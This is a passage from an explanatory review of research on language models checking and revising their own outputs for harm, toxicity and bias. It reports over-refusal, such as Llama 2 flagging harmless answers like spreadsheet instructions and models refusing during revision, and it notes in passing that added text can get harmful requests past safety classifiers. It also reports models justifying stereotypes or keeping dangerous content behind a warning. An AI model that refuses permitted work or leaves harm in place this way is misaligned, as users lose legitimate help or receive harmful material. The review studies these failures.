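| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% |

These tests showed the model an answer and then asked whether the answer was harmful. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers and 80% of GPT-3.5's as harmful. The flagged answers included instructions for opening a spreadsheet.

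False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If 10 in 1,000 answers were harmful, a filter with Llama 2's error rates on its own answers would catch nearly all 10 but also block about 89 harmless ones. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 50 harmless answers, so its true false-alarm rate could still be around 6%. The researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases.

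Attackers can add text to a request to get past safety measures. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that models still recognized harmful content when such additions caused dedicated safety classifiers to miss it, although some attacks on the model doing the screening also worked.

### Toxicity scores as feedback

A classifier can supply external feedback on rude or abusive text. In CRITIC, Gou and colleagues used Perspective API, which scores a text for overall toxicity and for each of six attributes, such as insult and profanity. The model then rewrote the text using these scores.

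*N-Critics* (2023) combines feedback from several classifiers. In one example, a model continued a complaint about automated phone voices with the words "damn about our frustrations or our time". One classifier gave the text a toxicity score of 57% for profanity, and another gave it 25%. Prompted with these results and a request for a safer continuation, the model wrote a new version that scored 3.5%.

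Gou and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score and whether any continuation scored above 50%. Both measures are sensitive to rare failures. If each continuation has a 5% chance of scoring above 50%, at least one of the 25 will do so 72% of the time, and even a 1% chance produces at least one 22% of the time.

The classifier seems important, since Kamoi and colleagues list the version in which the model scores its own toxicity among the negative results. But the same classifier guides the revision and measures the outcome, so a lower score may partly reflect toxic wording that the classifier misses.

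### When is harm easy to recognize?

A model usually has to redo part of a calculation to find an error in it, but an insult is visible in the text, and the model can remove it without new facts. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, note that this applies more to toxicity than to stereotypes, which a text may only imply.

Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, suggest that a review can also help because a model may overlook safety while performing another task, such as translation. They collected 445 offensive French sentences and 482 harmless ones that three small models had all translated into English. On review, GPT-4o mini blocked 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept about 98% of the harmless ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash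 blocked only 36% of the offensive ones.

All three models had previously failed to refuse the offensive sentences, so some of the improvement may come from a second attempt alone. The GPT-4o mini result is also from the best of seven review prompts, and the model's overall accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% across them.

Seeing the finished answer helped GPT-4o mini avoid unnecessary refusals. When it judged only the French request, it caught the same share of offensive sentences but kept just 82.9% of the harmless ones. Gemini did better when it judged the request alone.

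Harm is harder to recognize when it depends on context. The same study counted "he" or "she" as biased in a description of a generic professional, but not in a text about Nelson Mandela. GPT-4o mini correctly classified 77.0% of the biased answers and 94.3% of the unbiased ones. Gemini's output defended calling a flight attendant "she" on the grounds that language mirrors reality. In a test of political neutrality, GPT-4o mini identified every partisan answer but also rejected about 12% of the balanced ones.

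### Asking for a harmless answer first

Kamoi and colleagues' objection to weak first prompts also applies here, because in many studies the first prompt includes no instruction to avoid harm. In *Constitutional AI*, for example, only the later prompts included one.

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) showed that models trained with human feedback produced less harmful output when told to avoid harm. This ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters, though *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. The models receive the instruction before they write an answer, so this "moral self-correction" is not post-hoc correction.

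Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on 2,118 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Each question describes two people but doesn't give enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is always "unknown". The instruction was "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". For self-correction, the model first reasoned step by step under this instruction, then scored its answer on logic, completeness and objectivity and revised it up to three times. These are the percentages of right answers:

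| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with instruction | Step-by-step answer with instruction | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.7 | 65.3 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.3 | 91.1 | 86.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.2 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 92.1 |

Self-correction improved the step-by-step answers by 3 to 5 points. But the best first answers came from prompting for a direct answer with the instruction, which takes a single call. Compared with those answers, self-correction scored 3.2 points lower for GPT-3.5, 1.1 higher for GPT-4o mini and 2.7 higher for Llama 3, using up to seven calls. A vote among four step-by-step answers added at most 2.1 points, probably because a model tends to repeat the same stereotype.

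Even these small gains may overstate how much revision helps. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would score 100%, so the test can't detect when a model has become too cautious to answer questions that have a clear answer.

The models were better at judging their answers in a new conversation. One question asked whether a Hindu or a Mormon visitor to a farm was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o mini chose the Hindu and, in the same conversation, gave its reasoning the top score. A separate instance of GPT-4o mini gave it zero and pointed out the stereotype. Llama 3 caught 45% of its wrong answers in the original conversation and 74% in a new one, which raised its final accuracy from 92.1% to 94.8%. This fits the earlier evidence that models are more critical of text that doesn't appear to be their own.

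Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, tested longer lists of principles. The model sees the whole list before it answers, so the first answer meets Kamoi and colleagues' objection. It then rates its answer on each principle from 1 to 5 and revises it if any rating is below 3. GPT-4.1 judged how often the answers violated a principle:

| Model | 12 principles: first answer | 12 principles: final answer | 10 principles: first answer | 10 principles: final answer |
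|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

This is good evidence that revision can add to what an instruction achieves alone. However, some of the principles were deliberately unusual, such as one that asks for a historical parallel from a non-Western context. The results therefore show that revision helps a model follow a long list of demands, but not necessarily that it removes harm.

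When the principles were just to be helpful, honest and harmless, GPT-4.1 mini's first answers violated them in 0.27% of judgments, which left almost nothing for revision to fix. The rate after revision was 0.20%. An adapted version of Self-Refine ended at 0.53% and used 58 times as many tokens as the first answer. With 500 requests and three principles, these rates would correspond to 4, 3 and 8 violations in 1,500 judgments, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

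### When revision lowers fairness scores

*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) reported much worse results for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Prompted self-correction lowered every model's average score across six fairness tests and two reasoning tests, by 6.5 to 13.5 points.

The effect varied widely between tests. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.5% to 57.8% on one set of stereotype questions, UnQover, but fell from 69.8% to 50.2% on another, BBQ. Qwen3 8B fell from 72.4% to 20.6% on a fairness test based on online comments. In a related experiment, models asked to revise often refused or wrote incoherent answers, which could explain this drop.

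Models that noticed a stereotype often failed to correct it. When the researchers forced a model to begin its reasoning with a biased statement, it wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 12% to 33% of cases. Even then, it usually went on to justify the stereotype. After a model was fine-tuned to correct biased reasoning, self-correction raised its score instead of lowering it, but only by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

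### Do more rounds help?

Liu, Mao and colleagues repeated the instruction to avoid harm for up to ten rounds. When a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote toxic text, toxicity fell and leveled off within about six rounds. On questions about social bias, the model reached its best score in the first round and stayed there.

In that first round, the instruction came with the original question, so the model had no earlier answer to revise. On the bias questions, this initial instruction therefore produced the whole gain, and later revisions added nothing. The stability also depends on the instructions staying the same. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction in some rounds of the toxicity task, the model's internal activity immediately shifted toward toxicity, even after several rounds of moral instructions.

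### Does the change go deeper than the wording?

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that moral self-correction is superficial because the instruction makes a moral answer more likely, but the model doesn't recognize what was wrong with its first one. As evidence, the paper reports that the model's internal activity hardly changes, that it fails to detect toxic phrases, and that its revisions merely add text to the old answer. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also found that models rely on shortcuts. A model may recognize that its answer is immoral but have trouble identifying the cause.

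*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models can't use external feedback effectively either. The BBQ results suggest that this depends on the feedback. With comments from Llama 3, GPT-3.5 improved from 58.7% to 93.8%, so it could correct most of its biased answers once a better critic had found them.

A superficial change may be good enough if the revised answer is harmless, but revision can also improve the wording and leave the harmful content in place. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found this problem when they tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They disabled the models' tendency to refuse, then had them answer 90 harmful requests, criticize their answers and revise them.

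The two models based on Llama produced far fewer harmful answers after revision. But when Llama 3.1 failed, it often identified the problem and added a warning but left the dangerous content in place. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 more often missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. All four models did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, so they seem to have had relevant knowledge that they didn't always use when critiquing their own answers.
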